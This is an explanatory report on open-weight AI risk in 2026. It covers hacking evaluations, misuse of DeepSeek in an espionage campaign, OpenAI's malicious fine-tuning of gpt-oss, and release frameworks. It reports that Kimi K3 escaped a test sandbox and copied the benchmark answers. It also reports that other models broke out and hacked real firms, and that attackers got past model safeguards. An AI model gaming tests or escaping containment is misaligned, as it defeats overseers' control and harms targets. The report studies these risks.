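Less than three weeks later, a competitor released a measurement of this kind when Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave figures for how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but he thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that. Leading laboratories usually treat such data as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

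The measure is log-perplexity. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens in the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a model that always predicted the next token with certainty would score zero. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model about 0.76, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. With natural logarithms, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. Although the differences look small, Pachocki says the model at 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

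OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the models' log-perplexity scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate, compared with about one year at the new rate.

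The figures cover only pretraining, so they miss the later stages of training, which produced nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The two models score about the same despite being almost three years apart, as thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation, whereas METR thought AI was the main cause at Anthropic. The causes may differ between the two companies, but neither has published enough for outsiders to find out.

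Still, the release makes it harder to defend withholding everything. Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi, suspects that METR's unredacted report contains the equivalent scores for Anthropic's models, and argues that OpenAI's decision shows such scores can't be very commercially sensitive. That goes a little too far, since a company with a different position in the market may have more to lose, though a score like this plainly doesn't reveal a company's roadmap.

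McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks. When thezvi wrote about OpenAI's release, Anthropic had not published comparable figures. He guessed that the reason was legal, since Anthropic was in a quiet period until 14 December after its stock market listing, and investors might sue over a number missing from its prospectus.

Microsoft responded with a figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are comparable because Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the same test code and both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Companies that divide it differently would need another unit, such as the average per byte of text, and a test set that all of them could use. OpenAI's test code is private, so people outside the two companies cannot repeat either measurement,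 but anyone who doubts a figure for OLMo 3 can download the checkpoint and measure it again.

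## Chinese open-weight models in 2026: the security objection

Few people worry that criminals will download OLMo 3, because stronger models are easy to get. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Z.AI (which makes the GLM models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen). Critics of open weights had long predicted that hackers would use such models. In October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese-linked espionage group had used DeepSeek in attacks on more than 200 organisations. Hackers also used closed models that year, so it is hard to tell how much open weights added to the damage.

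### How far the open models trail

The gap between closed and open models gives defenders time. If a closed model can break into a company network in February and no open model can do so until June, companies have four months to find and fix their weaknesses.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months for hacking skills. AISI, the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, gave the models 70 short tasks and five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst with little security knowledge could do to ones that call for ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

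The upper figure comes from a longer test on a simulated corporate network, The Last Ones. A model has to complete a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks, and they lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had shown a gap of 6 to 10 months.

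These figures cover only hacking. CAISI (2026), the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. It agreed with AISI that GLM-5.2's hacking skills were close to Opus 4.6's. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed by less in hacking than overall, though one model is too few to establish a pattern.

A lag in months also doesn't show how much better the newest closed models are. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen. Moonshot released Kimi K3 three months later, and it was far behind the leading models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one benchmark, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and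 GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker hijack the target. The best American models achieved it on about 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average.

Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap further but still trailed the leading models. In tests by the security research firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

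Open models may also appeal to attackers because they are cheap to run. AISI estimates that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far as the other two, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5.

### What the models refuse to do

AISI and CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The tests therefore overstate the difference in what a malicious stranger could get from each model.

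SaferAI, a non-profit, found the same problem with GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI placed the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in the evaluation, while Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not complete the hacking benchmark on it. Scores alone could therefore make Opus look like the weaker model.

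GLM-5.2 has some safeguards. In its full assessment, CAISI found that the model blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than American models did, and that it seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open models. But people who run the model on their own machines can get around these protections.

Refusals also complicate a 2026 study by the research organisation RAND, which tested whether seven AI agents (models that can use other software to carry out a task) could choose and operate biological software, databases and laboratory platforms. *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026) reports that the leading models picked a suitable tool about 80% of the time but repeatedly failed at realistic work that combined several steps. GLM-5.1 was the most successful, but Anthropic's models refused most of the tasks, and RAND did not try to get around the refusals.

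GLM-5.1's first place is therefore weak evidence that it knows more biology than Claude. A model that could complete 90% of the tasks but refused four out of five would score about 18% and rank below a much less able model that attempted everything. The willing model may still be more useful to someone who wants to do harm. RAND concluded that agents could reduce the expertise a malicious person needs, but it tested only the first steps with these tools. On GeneBench-Pro, a set of hard genetics problems that OpenAI wrote, the newer GLM-5.2 ranked very low. OpenAI had an interest in that comparison, but the result suggests that operating biological tools well is different from doing good research with them.

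Some closed models often fail to refuse dangerous requests. On a test by the biosecurity group SecureBio, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49% for refusing such requests, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95%. Claude was also more cautious with harmless requests, answering 82% of them while Gemini answered all of them. A closed developer can strengthen safeguards that turn out to be weak, but may choose not to.

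### Kimi K3 cheats on a test

In August 2026 the firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had got out of a test environment. The firm was testing the model's defensive skills and had left an internet connection open by mistake. K3 found the connection, downloaded the benchmark's answers and copied the solution, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). Frontier had built the environment with AISI's benchmark software, which may explain why Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) and other reports place the incident at AISI.

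K3 did not attack anyone, but in the same weeks models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped their test environments and hacked real companies. Cyber Security News (2026) distinguishes the OpenAI case, in which agents exploited a flaw to get out and then broke into Hugging Face, from the Claude and K3 cases, in which testers had left internet access open. The American companies had kept these models' weights private and still lost control of what the models did, so these accidents are not an argument against open weights.

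Frontier thought K3's behaviour was worse in one respect, because anyone could download K3, whereas the American models were either unreleased or running with safeguards that testers had deliberately lowered. Yaron Singer, who runs Frontier, said that K3's lack of guardrails made it "a very good hacking model". The incident doesn't support that claim, because K3 took a shortcut that somebody had left open, which is evidence of poor restraint. The British and American tests are better evidence of its hacking skill, and K3 finished well behind the leaders in them.

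### The attacks of October

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) is the most detailed account of an open-weight model used in a real campaign. Vapor Panda is the company's name for a China-linked espionage group, and ARTEX is a program that lets AI models carry out intrusions under a person's direction. The group began using ARTEX on 17 October. Over the next 11 days it attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

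CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine organisations. It also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets had been compromised, though it had only moderate confidence in some of those, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). All of this comes from CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that the company's report cites no confirmation from a government or a victim.

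The campaign is good evidence that AI lets a small team attack more targets. CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that a person types up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Other researchers told Bloomberg that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). But these figures compare hacking with AI to hacking without it. Measuring the marginal risk of open weights would require knowing what the same hackers could have done with closed models.

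The hackers could probably have done a good deal without Chinese open-weight models. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX's documentation suggests it also works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days before its report on Vapor Panda, CrowdStrike described four other hacking groups that attacked targets such as health care organisations in Argentina and government bodies in Brazil and Colombia between May and August. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) reports that they used mostly Claude and some DeepSeek, and that all four got around the models' safeguards.

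How Vapor Panda accessed DeepSeek also matters. If the group ran its own copy, nobody could have cut off its access. If it used a hosted service, it did not depend on the public weights, and the host could have closed its account.

The best evidence on the other side is the case of a Chinese-speaking hacker who tried Claude, OpenAI's Codex and several other tools before settling on DeepSeek. Callahan (2026), in *DeepSeek Became the Attack Engine Because It Had the Fewest Guardrails*, draws on an investigation by the security team Unit 42 and attributes the choice to the model's lack of safety controls. If that is right, the safeguards on closed models deterred this attacker, but an open model was available instead. This is a single case reported second-hand, but a claim about added harm needs this kind of evidence.

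Counting incidents won't settle the matter, because misuse of a closed model is easier to discover. Anthropic can search its own records, and its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes state-linked groups, criminals and spyware vendors misusing Claude. When someone runs open weights privately, the developer has no such records to search. CrowdStrike recovered Vapor Panda's records because the attackers' own server had intermittently exposed them. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports a study by the security group Cisco Talos in which hackers used mostly closed models, but the researchers worked from files that hackers had left exposed, including records from Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Such a sample is weak evidence of how many hackers run open models and leave no trace.

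Anthropic's report also suggests that restricting access works for the strongest models. The cases it describes involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and only one, a case of illicit distillation, involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models. So in 2026 hackers could often get similar help from open models and ordinary closed ones, which limits how much harm the open weights added. An open model as capable as Mythos would give them help they could not easily get elsewhere, and the added harm could be far larger.

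### Defenders use open models too

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, cites the episode as evidence that closed models are not inherently safer. The stronger lesson is that defenders with an open model don't depend on another company's filters, which can lead to refusals. Someone investigating an attack has to examine hostile code and ask how it works, and a cautious model may mistake those questions for an attacker's.

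Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated because defenders adapt more slowly than attackers, and he says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital can't. His objection is strongest for organisations with old equipment and few security staff. A software company that can fix its product and send the update to every customer is much better placed, so the same open model may help some defenders and leave others worse off.

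### Chinese developers hold back

In August Z.AI delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It used the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, and it warned organisations about flaws in their systems. Other companies went further in the autumn. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November. Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights.

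Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing material on cyberattacks from training data was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", but not perfect. Withholding weights protects more reliably against modification, but Alibaba also had a commercial reason to do it, since customers who can't download its best model have to pay for access.

Bloomberg connects these decisions with a 16 October proposal by China's commerce and science ministries to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control list. The proposal would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds that it would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology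 for discovering security flaws. But Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, so the company may have begun reducing the model's skills before it saw the draft.

The draft would also require licences to export the weights and unpublished core technology of the most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes three thresholds, any one of which would bring a model under the rule:

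- Its training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, a measure of size that roughly corresponds to the number of weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, usage or safety.

No Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used only about a fifth of that amount. Kimi K3 and three other models exceeded the second. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists GLM-5.3 at 320 billion parameters, less than a sixth of the limit. Yet the model did better than any other open model in Irregular's attack tests, so size is a poor guide to the danger that worries the ministries. A model like GLM-5.3 would come under the rule only through the top-ten test, which does not specify a ranking body and leaves officials a great deal of discretion.

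The rules also serve China's economic interests. In ChinaTalk's view, the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property, while those on cyber tools are aimed more directly at state security. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry cites the risk that malicious groups could attack infrastructure and says it wants AI to stay under human control.

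### What export controls can reach

Export controls can stop a company from publishing weights, but they cannot retrieve weights that are already public. China's draft rule exempts open-source technology in the public domain and offers automatic licences for some open-source exports. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption gives companies a reason to rush to release large models before the rule takes effect. Even ordinary software is hard to withdraw. The developer of ARTEX removed the original code in October because people were misusing it, but copies still circulate.

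A ban on exports also does little to stop attackers inside China. Vapor Panda has links to China, and a Chinese group could keep using a Chinese model even if the weights never left the country. The draft might keep the strongest models from foreign criminals, but it would not have prevented the October campaign, which used a model whose weights were already public.

The United States cannot order Z.AI or DeepSeek to keep their weights private. It can regulate American companies that host Chinese models, but users can run downloaded copies elsewhere. It has much more power over American developers of closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export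 Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Fable 5 came back on 1 July. The order was crude but took effect at once, and no government could have shut off GLM-5.2 in the same way.

Companies must already register exports of the 40 technologies while the Chinese draft is pending. According to ChinaTalk, the ministries allowed a month for comments. Infobae reported on 17 November that the draft was still a proposal.

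After Alibaba and Tencent had acted, DeepSeek announced that it might stop publishing the weights of some models. Its new policy covers cybercrime, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control, according to the Bulgarian news article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. If a model is at or beyond the frontier in one of these areas, DeepSeek may withhold its weights unless an internal analysis documents a margin of safety. This is a notable change in China, where, by one count in October, nine leading companies had published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models. But DeepSeek would judge the margin itself, and the policy may seldom apply. If "frontier" means the best model in the world, a company that trails the leaders by five months can keep publishing models capable of helping an attacker.

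## gpt-oss and Z.AI's framework: deciding whether to release weights

Two other developers have publicly described how the kind of analysis DeepSeek promises could work. OpenAI carried one out in August 2025 for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released that month, and published the results. In 2026, Z.AI and Concordia AI wrote a general procedure for anyone releasing open-weight models at or near the frontier.

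### Why OpenAI misused its own model

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker can retrain. Before the release of gpt-oss-120b, they therefore trained one version of it to stop refusing, and further versions to be as good as possible at dangerous biology or at hacking. They call this malicious fine-tuning, and they kept the altered weights private.

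When testing gpt-oss, OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of millions of dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's training methods are probably better than most attackers', so the tests should come fairly close to the worst such an attacker could achieve.

OpenAI measured the results against its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the framework's High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Testing for this by imagining a rich and skilled attacker makes sense because a skilled team can alter a model once and pass it on to novices who could not have altered it themselves.

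To see whether the altered model would reach High, the researchers compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. To see whether its release would advance what open-weight models could already do, they compared it with three Chinese ones: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. They did not try malicious fine-tuning for AI self-improvement, the framework's remaining category, because they thought gpt-oss was too far from High for it to matter.

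### What the altered model could do

OpenAI easily reduced the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on general tests.

One biology test consisted of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after malicious fine-tuning it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released version would have revealed almost nothing about this capability.

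The altered model did worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It stayed below the experts' score even though OpenAI had given it extra training on exactly that skill. Compared with o3, it was one point better on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, and worse on the other three internal biology tests. (OpenAI ran these tests on a nearly finished model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the release version, puts o3 ahead on tacit knowledge too.)

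The altered model was generally the best of the open-weight models in biology, though often by a small margin. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of R1 on one test of laboratory procedures. Its clearest lead was on TroubleshootingBench, a new set of questions, unavailable online, that scientists wrote from procedures they had used themselves. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

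The comparison was uneven because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model. The Chinese models would presumably have scored higher after similar fine-tuning, so the tests probably exaggerate gpt-oss's lead over them. This supports OpenAI's claim that the release added little. The uneven comparison also means that nobody had measured the worst the existing open models could do.

Extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss remained below o3. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. The model with extra training mostly failed because it misjudged how long its tools would take, abandoned promising approaches, or gave up and guessed.

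An attacker can also try repeatedly. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws on a private machine, but it is much less practical against a live network, where hundreds of failed attempts are likely to attract attention.

Findings that open models are bad at hacking go out of date quickly. Less than a year after these results, Kimi K3 finished AISI's attack on a simulated company network. The networks were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

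### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as highly urgent. It added training data on faulty laboratory procedures, created TroubleshootingBench, and distinguished tasks the model refused from tasks it could not do.

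METR (2025) describes how narrow its part was. OpenAI would consider only proposals it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The first test transcripts METR received came from an altered version of another model, o4-mini. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, under a nondisclosure agreement. METR says its conclusions did not change, but it had to delete a comparison with an earlier draft of the paper. OpenAI says it incorporated 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to 8.

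METR mainly objects to the definition of High. The older model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find errors in published laboratory procedures. OpenAI seemed to rely heavily on that one test in judging that o3, and therefore gpt-oss, was below High. The new TroubleshootingBench somewhat strengthened OpenAI's case, since o3 also fell short of the experts on it.

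The choice of baseline matters just as much, because it can determine whether a model passes or fails. On the tacit-knowledge test, according to the model card, every model beat the 63% scored by a strong individual expert. None reached 80%, the experts' score when OpenAI took their most common answer to each question. OpenAI has not published its criteria. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR suggests publishing fixed thresholds, or at least showing any changes to the public or to outside reviewers before testing begins. Otherwise, nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that it changed the thresholds after seeing the scores.

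OpenAI rejected three of the urgent recommendations. It declined to rerun every test with a method that makes several attempts and keeps the best, because it expected little gain. It also kept ProtocolQA, which a reviewer had wanted to drop as an imperfect measure of real danger.

In the third rejected proposal, which bears directly on marginal risk, a reviewer asked OpenAI to count closed models' refusals as failures. This would show the gaps an open model could fill, since an attacker might use closed models for the steps they will help with and an open model for the rest. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its test questions, most of which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. That is a fair reason not to run the calculation on those questions, but it also means the tests provide little evidence of how much an attacker gains from a model that will never refuse.

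*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, criticises the decision for relying on a changing standard and an internal framework, without external oversight. The criticism about oversight is right about the decision itself, because no reviewer could stop the release, but it is too strong if it refers to the tests, because outsiders did improve the method. The article also reports that people have since published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards. OpenAI has continued to release some weights. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models built on gpt-oss that check text against a policy the user writes.

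### Marginal risk in numbers

An example with invented figures illustrates the "moving target". Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year at some serious crime using existing tools, and each attempt has a 0.10% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 1,000 × 0.0010 = 1.0 a year. A developer then publishes a model that raises the chance to 0.12%, and the expected number becomes 1.2. The release adds 0.2 expected successes a year, or one every five years.

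Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful the crime is. One extra successful fraud every five years would be a minor drawback of a useful model, but almost no benefit would outweigh an extra epidemic.

Capability tests mainly provide evidence about how likely an attempt is to succeed, but a release can also change how many people try. If the new model is so cheap and cooperative that attempts rise to 1,500, the expected number of successes becomes 1,500 × 0.0012 = 1.8. The release has now added 0.8, four times as much as before, with the same test scores. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only scores, and not factors such as how easy a model is to run. Ease of running may be important for gpt-oss. The larger model fits on a single high-end chip and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, so people could use them without the hardware that the largest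 open models require.

The answer also depends on the attacker, since a model might greatly help an amateur but add nothing for a trained biologist. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, wants developers to specify the attacker before they test, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. The profile covers technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would at least stop developers from choosing the most reassuring attacker after seeing the results.

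### The moving baseline

Suppose five developers publish models one after another, and each finds that its model raises the risk by 20% compared with the best one already available.

| Release | Expected successes a year | Increase over the previous model | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | – | – |
| First | 1.20 | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 1.44 | 20% | 44% |
| Third | 1.73 | 20% | 73% |
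| Fourth | 2.07 | 20% | 107% |
| Fifth | 2.49 | 20% | 149% |

After five releases, the risk has multiplied by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, even though each developer raised it by only 20%. A rule that permits any increase of up to 20% would permit all five releases, and the next five too. A limit of 1.5 expected successes, measured from the start, would have stopped the third release.

The baseline for gpt-oss changed while OpenAI was still testing it. OpenAI at first compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better than R1, by about 3 to 5 points when R1 could browse the web. Then Alibaba and Moonshot released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added them to its own comparison and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the open frontier. SecureBio had finished its analysis too early to include them. OpenAI was right to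 consider the new models, but they strengthened its case for release without making gpt-oss any safer.

A defender of marginal risk can reply that a fixed baseline doesn't account for what attackers already have. Suppose the first four models in the table are public and a fifth developer has a model exactly as dangerous as the fourth. Releasing it would add almost no risk, because attackers can already download the fourth model, but measured from the original baseline it would count as a 107% increase. Keeping the weights private would deprive researchers and businesses of a useful model while doing very little to hinder attackers.

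The reply is correct about a developer acting alone. But if nobody applies a fixed limit, no release will ever be judged to go too far. Marginal risk is the right way to estimate what one company would prevent by holding back, but developers should use total risk to decide when they should all stop. A fixed limit therefore works best if every capable developer observes it, which is hard to arrange among competitors in different countries.

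Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases that each add little risk could gradually bring open models to a dangerous level. In principle, OpenAI's High threshold sets an absolute limit, but as METR pointed out, outsiders don't know exactly where that limit is or whether it stays in place.

### The procedure from Z.AI and Concordia

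OpenAI's paper describes tests of a single model, while the framework by Tse and colleagues covers a model's whole life in six stages. The developer identifies the risks, sets thresholds, and analyses the model before development, before release and after release. The developer then evaluates whether the remaining risk is acceptable, reduces it where possible, and assigns responsibility for each of these steps. The framework is adapted from a more general one by Concordia and Shanghai AI Lab, which assumes that the developer can restrict access, monitor use and reverse a release.

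For the thresholds, Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh four dimensions together. *Deployment environment* covers where and under what supervision people will use the model. *Threat source* is whoever or whatever could cause harm, including malicious users, human error and faults in the model. *Enabling capability* is what the model can do that makes the harm possible. *Societal resilience* is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover. The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and the release crosses the threshold when that danger exceeds what society can absorb.

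If a model that is good at finding software flaws is released openly, it may run on private machines that nobody monitors. One skilled team can remove its safeguards and upload the result for thousands of less skilled users. The developer therefore has to judge the model by what a well-funded team could do with it, including by fine-tuning it. Society may be able to cope with the danger if software companies can find and repair most flaws within days, but the same model may be too dangerous to release if hospitals take months to install the repairs.

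This is why the framework sets stricter triggers for open models than for closed ones. When a company hosts a closed model, its filters and account bans can prevent some harmful use. As a hypothetical example, if they stopped four out of five harmful requests, publishing the same weights would let five times as many succeed. An open model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of capability. Tse and colleagues say the thresholds could rise again if open release strengthens defenders enough.

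The framework also covers a broader range of attackers than OpenAI's review did. METR notes that OpenAI's review left out the possibility that a better-funded organisation, such as a biology start-up, might retrain gpt-oss extensively and publish the new weights for others to build on. The most capable attackers in the framework have resources comparable to the developer's, and the framework covers what happens when they pass altered models on.

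However, the framework gives no numbers for the four dimensions and no rule for combining them. Tse and colleagues call for "holistic judgment", and OpenAI described its own decision to METR in nearly the same terms. Some judgment is unavoidable because nobody can measure societal resilience precisely, but two developers could follow the framework honestly and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

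After the analysis, the developer puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights if the risk is broadly acceptable even for versions stripped of safeguards or fine-tuned to do harm. In the yellow zone, it should restrict access or release the model in steps. In the red zone, it suspends the release. The developer should repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training, the tools the model can use or the form of release.

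Tse and colleagues ask developers to review the cumulative trend across releases periodically. But their framework still uses a moving baseline elsewhere, because it matches the intensity of testing to a model's distance from the closed frontier. A model that exceeds the frontier needs the most intensive checks, while one well below it needs only simplified tests and industry self-governance. If closed models improve quickly, an open model soon qualifies for lighter treatment, even though it can still do everything it could before.

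### The missing risk

The framework's list of risks leaves out loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that people cannot stop or correct. Tse and colleagues say this is because there is no substantial evidence that open release makes the problem worse than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears.

The accidents of summer 2026 give this some support, since closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments too. But the framework's own account of open weights suggests recovery would be harder, because the developer cannot withdraw the model. Tse and colleagues also warn that flaws in a popular open model, including the ability to trick monitoring, spread to the products built on it. The absence of evidence is less reassuring than for a hosted service, because nobody can watch most private copies.

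The omission also makes the framework inconsistent. The red lines it adopts from the general framework include some for loss of control, but it has no analysis of how open release might lead a model to cross them.

### What binds Z.AI

The framework makes recommendations to developers in general and does not oblige Z.AI to follow them, although three Z.AI staff are among its eight named contributors. It gives no outside body the power to check a decision or block a release, and it sets no penalty for ignoring the advice. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework more explicitly commits the company to certain steps, but OpenAI too judges its own compliance.

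Z.AI's delayed release of GLM-5.3 is the framework's main practical example. The company first let selected security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered it as a service, and finally published the weights. Anyone could then download the model, so the remaining risk was that of a full release.

Anthropic later tested the published model, GLM-5.3. The model built working attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic also weakened the model's refusals while preserving most of its normal abilities. Because Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has argued against releasing such models, independent testers should repeat the work. If the results hold, they are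 hard to reconcile with a green rating, which must also cover altered versions. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release without assigning it to a zone.

The company also has reasons to favour release. Its founder, Tang Jie, told staff in a 2026 memo that real security comes from broad participation and that the company wanted frontier capabilities to be "as open and widely accessible as possible", according to Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*. (Zhipu is Z.AI's Chinese name.) He may be right about security, but someone with that view will probably put fewer models in the red zone than a sceptic using the same four dimensions.

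### Tiers set by outsiders

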